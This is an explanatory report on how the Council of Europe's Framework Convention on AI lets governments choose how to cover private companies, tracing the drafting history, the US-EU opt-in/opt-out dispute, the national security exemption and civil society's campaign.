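# How the Council of Europe's AI treaty let governments choose how to cover companies, and what advocates can learn from it

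## What the treaty requires of governments and of companies

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is the first binding international treaty on AI. It covers how AI can affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments that join must apply it to their own use of AI. Companies build and run many of the AI systems people encounter, but each government can choose whether to apply the treaty's rules to companies or address the risks they create by other means. Article 3 sets out this choice in a few sentences, and lawyers and parliamentarians disagree about how much the choice weakens the Convention.

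### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court in Strasbourg that enforces it. It is separate from the European Union, though all EU countries belong to it, along with the United Kingdom, Turkey, Ukraine and others. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in negotiating the AI treaty and may sign it.

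A framework convention is a loose kind of treaty. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Marcu, 2024), a short guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes it as an umbrella document that sets out principles and objectives and leaves stricter rules to domestic law. An ordinary convention imposes more concrete obligations and gives rights to people and companies, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025), a legal analysis from Lund University. The committee that studied the idea in 2020 saw three arguments for the looser form: detailed duties might be premature, more states would agree to be bound, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

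A treaty becomes law in stages, which news reports often blur. Adoption settles the text but binds nobody. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted this treaty on 17 May 2024, and it has been open for signature since 5 September 2024. By signing, a government shows that it intends to join. Under the general law of treaties, a signatory does not yet have to carry out the treaty, but it must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A government formally consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, usually after a vote in parliament. The duties begin when the treaty enters into force, a little over three months after it has received five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

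The duties are mostly in Chapters II to VI. A party (a state, or the EU, that has bound itself) must keep AI activities consistent with its human rights obligations and protect its democratic processes. It must give effect to principles on human dignity, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. It must ensure that AI systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented, that the people affected get enough information to contest a decision, and that they can complain to a competent authority. It must also have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, and it must consider whether some uses call for a ban. Much of this is worded as a duty to "adopt or maintain measures", so a country whose laws already meet the requirements need not pass new ones. The Explanatory Report, the official commentary that the Council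 of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty, adds that the drafters meant to create no new human rights, only to have existing ones applied to AI.

### Article 3(1), step by step

Under Article 3(1)(a), each party "shall apply this Convention" to AI activities of "public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf" (Council of Europe, 2024). Governments have no choice about this. According to the drafters' commentary, this category covers public bodies at every level down to the municipality, private persons exercising official authority, and companies working under a contract with a public body. The treaty therefore covers a firm's work running a benefits system for a ministry, whatever the government has decided about the private sector in general. Stoyanova attributes this to the ordinary rules of state responsibility, under which conduct that a state delegates or directs counts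 as its own, and expects disputes in borderline cases over what "acting on behalf" of an authority means.

Subparagraph (b), the private-sector clause, covers every other private actor. It first requires each party to "address risks and impacts" arising from these actors' AI activities in a way that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose. Article 1 defines that purpose as making AI activities "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". This duty binds every party, however it chooses to cover these actors.

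Each party must declare to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe how it intends to carry out the duty. It can either apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to private actors (full application) or take "other appropriate measures to fulfil the obligation". It may make the declaration when it signs or when it ratifies, so a government can sign before it decides.

A party may amend its declaration at any time. The sentence allowing this does not limit the direction of the change, so a government could move up to full application or back down from it. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report says the drafters expect the approaches of parties that decline full application "to develop over time", evidently meaning toward it, but the treaty does not require this.

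The clause ends by saying that, in carrying out the duty, a party may not derogate from or limit its existing international obligations to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This protects people in some countries more than in others. The European Convention on Human Rights binds all 46 members of the Council of Europe, and its court has long held that states must protect individuals against certain abuses by private actors. The United States, Canada and Japan never joined the Convention, so for them the clause preserves only the obligations they have accepted elsewhere.

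The Convention places these duties on states, which then have to address the conduct of companies, whereas the EU's AI Act directly regulates the firms that provide and deploy AI systems. The Convention also has exemptions that apply to public and private actors alike. It does not cover national defence, parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights.

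### Reservations and the federal clause

Many treaties allow reservations, which are formal statements that a state does not accept a particular provision. Article 34 forbids them with one exception, so no government can ratify the Convention and exclude its private-sector clause.

The exception, in Article 33, is for federal states. A federation may limit its obligations to those that fit its division of powers between the central government and its constituent states or regions. The Convention must still apply to the central government. Where a matter belongs to the regions, the central government must pass the provisions on to them with a favourable opinion and encourage them to act, but it need not compel them. The drafters accept in their commentary that "some variations in coverage may occur", but require that these rest on the constitution or on comparably fundamental principles. In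 a federation whose regions regulate areas such as private employment or consumer protection, this exception could reduce the coverage of companies further, beyond any reduction from the government's declaration under Article 3.

### How weak the second choice can be

The treaty does not define "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report comes closest in paragraph 29, which says that the obligation "does not necessarily require additional legislation" and that parties may use "administrative and voluntary measures". The paragraph also says that addressing risks is "not merely acknowledging those risks", and that a party has to adopt or maintain measures of some kind. A government would therefore be in breach if it made its declaration and then did nothing, but it might well comply by pointing to an old anti-discrimination statute and a voluntary industry code.

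In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, Babická and Giacomin, two lawyers at the International Commission of Jurists, object that neither the treaty nor the commentary clarifies what these measures can be. That is slightly overstated, given paragraph 29, but they are right that the guidance does not provide a usable standard. For instance, it does not specify how much of an industry a voluntary code must cover or what should happen when a company withdraws from one.

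The commentary is, by its own terms, not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, and Stoyanova treats it as an aid to reading the text. So a campaigner could argue that measures companies are free to ignore cannot make AI activities "fully consistent" with human rights, whatever paragraph 29 of the commentary allows. The argument is reasonable, but there is no obvious forum in which to win it. Article 29 of the Convention leaves parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choosing, and gives no court automatic jurisdiction.

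Stoyanova doubts that it matters which option a government picks. The second option "seems to imply" wider discretion, but the difference between the two is "hard to clearly distinguish". The drafters' commentary on Article 1 supports this view. It lists non-binding guidance and industry agreements among the ways of implementing the Convention as a whole, so a government that has chosen full application could use such measures too.

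The national parliamentarians in the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly took a harsher view before the treaty was adopted. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Assembly, Ævarsdóttir (2024) called the arrangement "far from ideal for legal certainty" and wrote that treating the private sector differently "creates a significant loophole". Ævarsdóttir argued that private entities develop and deploy many AI systems and that states already have a duty to protect people against abuses by private actors, so a treaty that lets governments treat the two sectors differently falls short of existing law. The Assembly approved the opinion unanimously.

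These positions seem less opposed than they sound. Stoyanova's doubt is mostly about means, which do look alike under the two options, but the options differ in what they require. A government that has chosen full application must be able to show that it has something in place for companies corresponding to each duty in Chapters II to VI, such as documentation, a route for complaints and risk assessment. A government that has chosen other appropriate measures has to meet only the general purpose in Article 1. "Loophole" is a fair word for what the second option permits, though not every government that chooses it will necessarily exploit it.

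### Why "opt-out" is a loose name

The terms "opt in" and "opt out" come from the negotiations. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) described a coalition led by the United States that wanted governments to be able to opt their companies in. The EU wanted companies covered, with an option for governments to take them out. Commentators then applied these terms to the final text and reached opposite conclusions. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, calls the second choice an "opt-out mechanism" and a "get-out clause" for the private sector. The National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* concluded from the same treaty article that the American "opt-in approach" seemed to have won.

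Neither "opt-out" nor "opt-in" describes Article 3(1)(b) well. An opt-out presupposes that companies are covered unless a government acts, and an opt-in that they are not. The article sets no default for Chapters II to VI, since every party must declare which option it chooses. If a party ratified without making that declaration, the text does not settle which option would apply. More importantly, under either option a party must still address private-sector risks, report on how it does so within two years to the Conference of the Parties (the meeting of ratifying governments), and have a domestic body or other mechanism to oversee compliance. The Council of Europe's announcement, republished in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), used the phrase "two ways of complying", which is closer to the text.

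Some summaries instead understate the treaty's coverage of companies. Marcu's guide describes the Convention as covering private companies only when they work on behalf of public authorities, which omits subparagraph (b). An advocate who repeats this description fails to hold governments to a duty they have accepted.

### One piece of hiring software, three applicants

An invented example shows the difference. A company sells software that reads job applications, scores them, and passes only the top fifth to a human recruiter. The commentary lists staff recruitment among the uses that could affect rights. Three people, each in a country where the Convention is in force, get a low score and hear nothing more. None can take a complaint under the Convention to an international court, because it provides no such route. Each has to rely on national law and practice, and the Convention affects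 them through what it requires their governments to include in that law and practice.

The first applicant went through a state employment office, so the whole Convention applies under subparagraph (a). The government must have measures under which the office assesses the software for risks, including discrimination, and tests it before use where appropriate. If the software can significantly affect human rights, the applicant should be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and to complain to an authority with power to act. But each government judges what counts as significant, which could keep the applicant from getting these protections. The duty to notify people is weaker. Governments need only "seek to ensure" that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and it is not obvious that having a form scored in the background counts as interacting. Stoyanova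 points out that a person who does not know that a system was used has little chance of challenging it.

The second applicant applied to a private employer in a country that has declared full application. On paper the position is nearly the same, because the government must take the same list of measures for private employers, and the applicant would look for them in domestic legislation. The EU's draft declaration, in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), would apply Chapters II to VI to companies through the AI Act. The protection may still be weaker than at the employment office, since the commentary allows governments to adjust requirements such as documentation to what different kinds of company can manage.

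The third applied to a private employer in a country that chose other appropriate measures. The Convention requires the government to do something about the risks of hiring software, but the applicant cannot tell from the text what the government has done. The measure may be a discrimination law that predates the software, under which the applicant can sue but may never find out that a program sorted the applications. It may be guidance from a labour ministry, or a code of conduct that the employer may or may not have signed. With a strict discrimination law and an active regulator, this applicant could do better than the second would in a country that declared full application but did little to enforce it. But if a later government lets a code of conduct lapse, the private-sector clause requires only some other appropriate measure, which need not include a right to find out why the application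 scored low.

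## How the rule on companies was negotiated

The first draft of the Convention covered both companies and public bodies, and required no declaration from governments. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), the Council of Europe body that negotiated the treaty from 2022 to 2024, eventually agreed on a clause that leaves each government much of the decision about how to cover companies. Only member states could vote in the committee, but observer states such as the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel also took part. The European Commission negotiated for the 27 EU countries.

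### The scope article, draft by draft

The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), dated 30 June, required parties to apply the treaty to AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". It excluded only national defence. A separate article added requirements for the public sector, including a legal basis for each system and training for the people using it.

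That extra article may explain a mistake in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the page on which the civil liberties group published the restricted draft. The page says the draft's rules apply only to public-sector systems, which Article 4 contradicts. The International Chamber of Commerce, which attended as an observer, described the scope correctly in *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022), a note to its members. The note reported that the draft covered the private sector "at this stage" and that states would very likely choose their own regulatory mechanisms.

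The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January, kept the words about public and private actors in its scope article but began to weaken the duties on companies. It moved some duties into a chapter for public authorities alone. A second chapter dealt with goods and services from either sector, including employment, housing and finance. Its main duty went no further than existing law, requiring AI to be compatible with domestic and international law "insofar as these require" public and private actors to respect human rights.

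The phrase disappeared from the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 July. The new article applied the treaty to AI systems with "the potential to interfere" with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and did not mention who ran them. The deletion looks more like a way of setting a dispute aside than a decision to exempt companies. The article was not limited to public bodies, so it could still cover everyone. An asterisk also marked it as wording that the chair had prepared with the secretariat and that the committee had not yet discussed. Stoyanova probably reads too much into the deletion in treating it as the point at which the drafters gave up regulating private actors directly.

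By 18 December 2023 the dispute was in the text. The Council of Europe published a draft with three options for the scope article:

- Option A repeated the July formula almost word for word. Ævarsdóttir, who followed the talks for the Parliamentary Assembly, supported it because it did not exclude private actors.
- Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and anyone acting for them. For private entities, each party would "take appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention".
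- Option C kept everything in scope, but for private entities a party needed only "to address progressively risks and impacts".

All three options included some duty concerning companies. The final text of March 2024 resembles a combination of Options B and C. It separates public from private actors, as Option B did, and requires parties to "address risks and impacts" from the private sector, but drops the word "progressively" that Option C used. It also added a declaration that each government must make.

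### Opt-in against opt-out

The declaration came out of a dispute over whether the treaty should cover companies by default. At a plenary in Strasbourg around the start of June 2023, the United States presented a proposal whose wording leaked to the news site Euractiv. According to Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023), a party could "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply within its jurisdiction" beyond AI that the government itself, or someone acting for it, designed, developed or used. Under this opt-in model, a government that declared nothing would have had no obligations regarding companies.

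Both models would have let each government decide whether to cover companies. The opt-out model would have covered them by default, so governments that wanted to exclude companies, rather than those that wanted to include them, would have had to act publicly. Euractiv observed that treaties normally work by reservations or opt-outs, and that an opt-in would spare a government "significant public embarrassment".

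In June 2023 Euractiv named the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel as supporters of the American effort to limit the treaty to public bodies. By January 2024 Akin Gump also listed Japan, and reported that all five governments had threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. The United Kingdom was a member state with a vote, although some press accounts call the whole group observers.

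At the start of 2024, the Commission opposed any automatic exemption. It argued that the American plan would weaken human rights protection in the private sector and conflict with international law, according to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*. But it also proposed an opt-out to keep the United States involved. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* reported that the plenary of 23 to 26 January could not choose between the two models. Akin Gump wrote that it was now largely up to the EU and the United States to settle the matter before the last plenary in mid-March.

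The draft circulated before that plenary contained several opt-out clauses. Under the toughest, a government could exclude companies only on strict conditions, and would still have had to take appropriate steps on the risks they created. Ævarsdóttir would have accepted this clause, since it covered companies by default and only a minority of states were likely to opt out. Instead, the committee produced the present clause in its drafting group, where only states could attend, so late that the plenary had no time for what Ævarsdóttir called "meaningful analysis and debate". The same compromise included the duty to report on private-sector measures.

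The interview-based study *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) concludes that the opt-in approach prevailed. That is roughly right about who gained, but the final text demands more than the American proposal of June 2023, which would have let a government stay silent about companies. Each government must now address the risks that companies create. It must also declare how, a requirement that Hoxtell credits to the Commission. The United States did secure one point: no government has to apply the detailed obligations to companies or ask to be excused from them.

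### What each side could accept

The American position had a legal basis. Congress was still debating whether and how to regulate AI, so the Biden administration could offer only what existing law allowed, mainly executive orders. Its order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. The administration could also accept rules covering contractors, because Congress had already given the government authority over companies working on its behalf. The American proposal was likewise limited to AI used "by or on behalf of" a party to the treaty.

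The US administration also had reasons to want a treaty. Hoxtell reports that it hoped to build agreement among democracies on how governments should use AI, partly because of US rivalry with China. A treaty covering only the public sector would have been enough for that purpose.

Industry supported the American position, but there is little sign that industry created it. SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* records that three trade groups wrote to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, to oppose binding requirements on companies. They argued that giving regulatory authority to an unelected European body could damage American leadership in AI. They were responding to a letter from opponents of the exemption, so the exemption was already under discussion. Companies in the negotiations were fairly quiet. They saw early on that the treaty would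 create no direct obligations for them, Hoxtell found, and in 2022 Microsoft even welcomed the aim of narrowing the gap between public and private sector rules.

In August 2022 the European Commission told EU governments to hold back from the negotiations, but it didn't receive its own mandate to negotiate until November. Hoxtell writes that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until then, so serious negotiation began only in spring 2023. They wanted the Convention to fit the EU's AI Act, which was still unfinished. The committee's original deadline of November 2023 slipped to March 2024.

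The AI Act also weakened the EU's reasons for holding out. It would bind companies in the EU regardless of the Convention, and EU officials knew that complying with it would satisfy the treaty. A strong default would extend coverage to companies elsewhere, but only if other countries joined. Germany, France, Spain, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Ireland, Hungary and Romania all put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text, according to Hoxtell. EU countries made up a majority of the voting members, but they could not force the United States to sign. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* noted during the final talks that the American, Canadian and Japanese delegations had no votes, yet the treaty would lose much of its reach without their signatures.

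Euractiv understood that the Council of Europe's secretariat had indulged the opt-in idea because it wanted a wide membership for the treaty. One anonymous source added that the organisation hoped Washington would pay for outreach on the new treaty, as it did for the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention. That claim deserves little weight without corroboration, since the source was explaining other people's motives.

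### National security, with the sides reversed

The EU side wanted national security exempted from the Convention, while the United States argued for covering it. The EU's position again came from the AI Act. When that law was negotiated, member states insisted that security and intelligence work was outside EU competence, and they won a broad exemption. They then gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the Convention.

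American officials, by contrast, argued that a national security exemption would let states that abuse human rights join the treaty, which would be open to governments around the world, and continue their national security work unchanged. Without the exemption, those states would have to accept limits on that work or stay out. Hoxtell reports that the United States gave way once it accepted that the EU and others could not change their positions.

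The wording of the national security exemption became looser between December 2023 and March 2024. Three of the four alternatives in the December draft protected only "essential" national security interests, and only "if" the activities were consistent with international law. The final article drops "essential" and exempts activities related to national security "with the understanding that" they are conducted consistently with international law. The earlier condition limited when the exemption applied, whereas the new phrase could be read as an assumption that states will follow international law.

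Each side therefore got an exemption, one for companies and one for intelligence agencies, on the issue where its own law left its negotiators the least room to compromise. The outcome alone doesn't show whether they traded one for the other, because both sides could have reached these positions separately. Records of the closed meetings might show whether anyone proposed a trade.

### How strong the evidence of American pressure is

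Most accounts say that American pressure weakened the private-sector clause. The public evidence supports some parts of that claim much better than others.

There is good evidence that the opt-in proposal existed. Euractiv saw the text and quoted it within days, and later reports and interviews are consistent with it. In an official account, Ævarsdóttir, who attended several plenaries, confirms that some negotiating states would not accept equal coverage of the public and private sectors, but she does not name them.

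The best-known leak, the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is of limited help. Published by Statewatch, it lists submissions from seven member states and one observer state, Japan, but none from the United States. Japan called the scope "unclear and too broad", an early objection, though not specifically to covering companies. Statewatch noted that the British comments, unlike some others, did not call for covering the private sector, and thought this seemed to match the American view. But an omission from comments labelled "initial official-level views" is weak evidence of a position.

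Hoxtell's study is the best source on the negotiators' reasons, but its account of the minimum the United States would accept rests largely on one numbered interview. Officials looking back also have some incentive to describe a policy preference as a legal impossibility. The study relies on Euractiv's reporting at several points, so agreement between the two is not always independent confirmation.

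The official records that could settle the matter are closed. Stoyanova found that the public papers from the ten plenaries do not show states' positions, and in April 2025 the secretariat confirmed by email that the preparatory documents, including those positions, were not accessible. The Council of Europe has kept such papers closed since the 1960s, so the restriction is not specific to AI. One published record makes the early leaks somewhat more credible. In February 2023 the committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, complained that people had disclosed particular delegations' positions, but in the remarks Stoyanova quotes he did not dispute what had come out.

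On this evidence, it is safe to say that the United States proposed the opt-in and pressed hard for it. Its pressure probably shaped the final clause, but it is harder to say how much, because several allies wanted the same thing and many EU governments cared more about membership than strict terms.

### Whether the concession was necessary

All five governments that had reportedly threatened to stay out of the treaty had signed it by September 2025. The United States was among the first signatories, in September 2024. The concession worked insofar as these governments signed, but a smaller one might have been enough.

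Under its legal argument, Washington needed some way to avoid applying the detailed obligations to companies, but this did not have to be an opt-in. An opt-out would have had the same legal result, because the United States could have excluded companies through a declaration. Campaigners made a similar point in a letter to Blinken, writing that if American law was the obstacle, the United States could take an exception for itself without asking others to give up safeguards. The remaining objection to an opt-out was political. Hoxtell writes that the final solution let the United States avoid "the political inconvenience of openly exempting companies" from a human rights treaty.

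The American position was also more flexible than it had sounded. Hoxtell reports that from the beginning the United States could accept binding rules only on public uses of AI. It then went beyond that stated limit by signing a treaty with duties concerning private companies too, probably because those duties are loose.

An opt-out might not have succeeded. Political embarrassment can keep a government from signing as effectively as a legal obstacle can, and the January plenary had the Commission's opt-out before it and failed to agree. The stricter versions that circulated before March were also dropped, though the public record does not show who rejected them or why. Winning the American signature probably required some way for governments to avoid applying the treaty to companies, but it is unproven that it required this particular one.

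### When the default was settled

The wording stayed open until the final days, but the range of likely outcomes narrowed well before then. In June 2022 the only proposed text covered companies outright. A year later the United States had a written alternative. By the end of January 2024 even the Commission, the strongest defender of coverage, was offering an opt-out, and the remaining dispute was over which governments would have to make a declaration. Option A still had supporters, but no major negotiating party seemed ready to let the talks fail for it.

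Anyone who wanted companies covered without exception probably had their best opportunity between the Zero Draft and the summer of 2023, before governments began bargaining over forms of exemption. For much of that time, the EU was absent or only just joining the negotiations. Its mandate decision of November 2022 was an early sign of when it could start to negotiate, and the AI Act debate showed what it could not concede on national security.

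Outsiders could also see much of the limit on what the American government could agree to. An advocate could have compared the executive branch's existing powers with each duty in the draft and asked officials which duties would need a new law from Congress. The answers would have helped separate duties the government could not carry out from duties it did not want to accept. The advocate could then have asked whether the government could sign a treaty that covered companies by default but allowed it to exclude them. The government could not have based a refusal on the lack of a statute, because excluding companies would have left it with no new obligations to enforce against them.

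## How civil society campaigned, and what it won

In January 2023, human rights groups asked for the Convention to cover companies, as the draft then did. They were still asking in March 2024, when governments settled the clause in a meeting the groups could not attend. The Council of Europe counted 68 representatives of civil society and industry as observers in the negotiating committee. Observers could speak in plenary meetings and propose wording, but they could not vote or join the drafting group, where governments worked out the text.

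### Plenary seats and a closed drafting group

The preparatory committee that planned the treaty from 2019 to 2021 included civil society groups, academics and companies in its work. Its successor, the CAI, decided in September 2022 that only potential parties to the treaty could join the drafting group. Six observers wrote to the chair, Thomas Schneider, to object, and asked to join the group or at least to watch it in silence. The six included AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group based in Washington.

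According to the minutes of the January 2023 meeting, the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023), four member states supported closer observation, but the committee upheld its decision. Schneider replied that involving outside groups did not mean opening every discussion to them. He promised a plenary before and after each drafting session. Observers would receive the new text within days, with reasons for the changes, and could propose amendments.

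How the rule began is disputed. Statewatch quotes a Euractiv report that the United States requested the exclusion to keep countries' positions from becoming public. According to the same report, the committee never formally agreed to it, but the secretariat, under American pressure, recorded it in the minutes as agreed. The January minutes treat the September decision as properly made, but the same secretariat prepared them, so they don't prove that it was. From January onward, at least, the exclusion had the committee's approval.

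Officials told Hoxtell that a states-only group would work faster and let governments speak more candidly, because leaks had been complicating the talks. Leaks were a real concern, but closing the group did not stop them, and the wording of the American opt-in proposal reached the press that June.

In Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes of CAIDP argued that closed drafting contradicted the committee's own terms of reference. In their view, the Council of Europe had followed the precedent of its cybercrime convention, a treaty about police cooperation, when it should have followed the recent update of its data protection convention, which civil society had helped shape. They also complained that many delegates now came from economic ministries and lacked human rights expertise.

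Schneider's procedure worked less well than he had promised. Hoxtell found that the drafting group's papers were confidential, so observers could not show them to their members for comment. Observers also had little time to respond, and often repeated written comments aloud in plenary to make sure governments acknowledged them. Even Ævarsdóttir, who represented the Parliamentary Assembly, could not enter the drafting group. Jan Kleijssen, who had directed the Council of Europe's work on the information society until January 2023, later shared others' unhappiness that the talks had moved away from the open model first envisaged.

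### From seven signatories to 92

Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), dated 28 January, was the first joint statement of the negotiations. Seven groups signed it, including AlgorithmWatch, CAIDP, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the Conference of INGOs, which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe. They asked for a treaty that covered both the public and private sectors "without blanket exemptions", along with bans on some uses, impact assessments for public bodies and independent oversight. On companies, they were defending wording already in the draft.

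Eleven groups signed the next statement, Digitale Gesellschaft's *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023), on 4 July. By then they knew that the committee was considering limits on the treaty's scope, and argued that such limits went against the committee's mandate to write a "transversal" treaty, one that applies across all sectors. Three days later the committee published the working draft that no longer mentioned public and private actors.

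In September the campaign turned to national security. According to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, civil society groups told governments they would accept either of two solutions. The treaty could leave national security out altogether, or it could treat it as a ground for restricting particular rights, if the restriction had a clear basis in law and was necessary and proportionate. This was the campaign's most carefully graded public demand, because the groups told negotiators what they would accept if they could not get their first choice.

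The public campaign grew quickly in January 2024, after the press reported on the dispute between the EU and the United States. CAIDP sponsored a letter signed by hundreds of AI experts, according to CADE. Campaigners also lobbied individual governments, addressing one appeal, *Open Letter Urges Government of Canada to Reject Private Sector Carve-Out*, to five Canadian ministers. EBU's *Civil society coalition calls for a comprehensive AI Convention* (2024) records that on 25 January Europe's public broadcasters joined a coalition calling for equal coverage of the public and private sectors and no blanket exemption for national security.

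The coalition's best-known text, AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), is dated 5 March, six days before the final round of negotiations. It lists 92 organisations, including Access Now, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), Reporters Without Borders and a federation of military trade unions. They asked governments to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. They wrote that letting states leave companies out would give those companies "a blank check".

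Official bodies raised similar concerns that month. Ævarsdóttir quotes their statements at length. On 11 March the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warned that limiting the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them would contradict its purpose. It also called the draft too general and "largely declarative", and objected that it banned nothing outright. The Supervisor had representatives in the EU's delegation, so this criticism came from within one of the two main negotiating parties.

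The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI), which brings together official human rights bodies from across Europe, spoke at the end of the last plenary on 14 March, after the committee had finished negotiating. It welcomed the provisions on complaints, human dignity and public consultation, but said that treating the private sector differently, and allowing non-binding measures for it, "creates an important protection gap".

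### The argument about where the harm comes from

The campaign mainly argued that a human rights treaty should cover the organisations whose AI affects people's rights, and that many of these are companies. The March letter described AI systems as "largely provided and often used by private companies". Caunes went further, in a passage that Hoxtell quotes, and attributed most of the risks to the private sector. That claim would be hard to measure, and the campaign did not need it, because the dispute was about private uses such as hiring, lending and running online platforms, and a substantial risk from those uses was reason enough to cover them.

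Supporters of a flexible text replied that fewer governments would join if the terms were stricter. Schneider argued that the treaty had to be binding but also had to let governments fit its obligations to their own laws.

Wide membership helps some people more than others. If a government joins only because it can avoid detailed rules for companies, people who deal with its public authorities still gain the Convention's full protections, but someone turned down by a private lender gains much less. Wide membership is therefore a good reason to want the treaty, but it does not resolve the complaint about companies.

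### The Parliamentary Assembly's opinion

The Parliamentary Assembly could comment on the treaty only after the negotiators had finished. It adopted its opinion on 18 April 2024 by 66 votes to none, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. None of the eleven amendments in the text Ævarsdóttir prepared would have closed the "significant loophole" for companies. Ævarsdóttir explained that reopening the compromise was unrealistic because governments had found it so hard to reach. The opinion instead urged all member states to choose to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratified it.

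On national security Ævarsdóttir would not compromise. One amendment would have allowed governments to restrict the treaty only where this was necessary to protect national security or defence, and another would have deleted the separate defence exemption. Others would have:

- required governments to create mechanisms for banning or limiting uses that are incompatible with human rights;
- added articles on health and the environment, whistleblowers and the role of parliaments;
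- given national oversight bodies the power to investigate and act on complaints.

Ministers adopted the treaty a month later with none of the eleven amendments. The security and defence exemptions stayed, and governments still only have to "assess the need" for a ban. The timetable probably explains much of this, because any amendment would have meant reopening a deal among dozens of governments, some of which had no seat in the Assembly. The opinion did give campaigners a unanimous parliamentary statement in favour of full application, which they could use once governments began to ratify.

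### What advocates lost and what they may have won

The July 2023 statement is the most detailed list of the groups' demands. The table compares its main points with the Convention as adopted.

| Demand in July 2023 | Result in the Convention |
|---|---|
| Cover public and private bodies | Covers public bodies in full; each government chooses how to address companies |
| No exemptions for national security or defence | Exempts both |
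| A broad definition of AI that includes all algorithmic systems used in decisions about people | Uses a narrower definition that leaves out simpler software following human-written rules |
| State rights as rights, not principles | States equality, privacy and others as principles |
| Put international human rights law above domestic law | Refers often to domestic law, though the commentary says this does not excuse breaches of international law |
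| Mandatory impact assessments for public bodies' systems and other high-risk systems | Requires governments to have measures for assessing risks and impacts |
| A public register of these systems, with assessment results | Requires no register |
| Clear criteria for bans | Lets each government decide which uses are unacceptable |
| Effective remedies | Requires a way to complain and, for systems that could significantly affect rights, information for contesting decisions |
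| Independent oversight in each country and at the Council of Europe | Requires national oversight, plus a conference of governments that can make non-binding recommendations |

Advocates won neither demand in their March letter. Hoxtell credits them with three gains: the duty in Article 16 to assess impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the wording that accompanies the security exemption, and language in the Explanatory Report on environmental impacts. Officials also told Hoxtell that civil society's arguments had influenced governments' positions. The credit for the three gains rests on a single anonymous interview, and other documents give reasons to doubt how much advocates contributed to each.

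Article 16 is the most valuable of the three, but Schneider had already proposed that the treaty contain "a general obligation to conduct an assessment" two weeks before the groups' first joint statement, according to the Council of Europe's minutes. Advocates may still have helped to keep or strengthen the duty, and some had argued for safeguards in the preparatory committee. Article 16 also falls short of what they wanted. The Council of Europe explains in its commentary that a government may carry out the assessment itself, by sorting AI systems into risk categories, and need not require one from every organisation that uses a high-risk system.

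The security wording is a doubtful victory, because most versions in the December draft already mentioned international law, and as a firmer condition. The final wording's reference to respect for democratic institutions may be an addition, since it was missing from the December option that Ævarsdóttir used as a model for the Assembly's amendment. The public record does not show who proposed that reference. Ævarsdóttir thought the final wording left a blanket exemption in place, and pointed out that governments need not even report how they use it.

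Advocates kept only part of what the early drafts had offered on the environment. The drafts of January and December 2023 had a separate article on protecting health and the environment, which the negotiators later removed. The commentary now says that risk assessments "can, where appropriate" consider the environment. That might help advocates arguing over how to design an assessment, but it doesn't require governments to do anything.

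### Why industry said little

Companies had the same formal access as civil society but used it less. Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Telefónica and the International Chamber of Commerce took part. Hoxtell found that their attendance at plenaries dropped considerably after the July 2023 working draft, which fits their early view that the treaty would create no direct obligations for them.

Civil society groups had also asked for a narrow definition of AI that matched that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The Convention adopted the OECD's definition almost unchanged. Governments had their own reasons to prefer a definition many of them already used, so this does not prove that lobbying worked.

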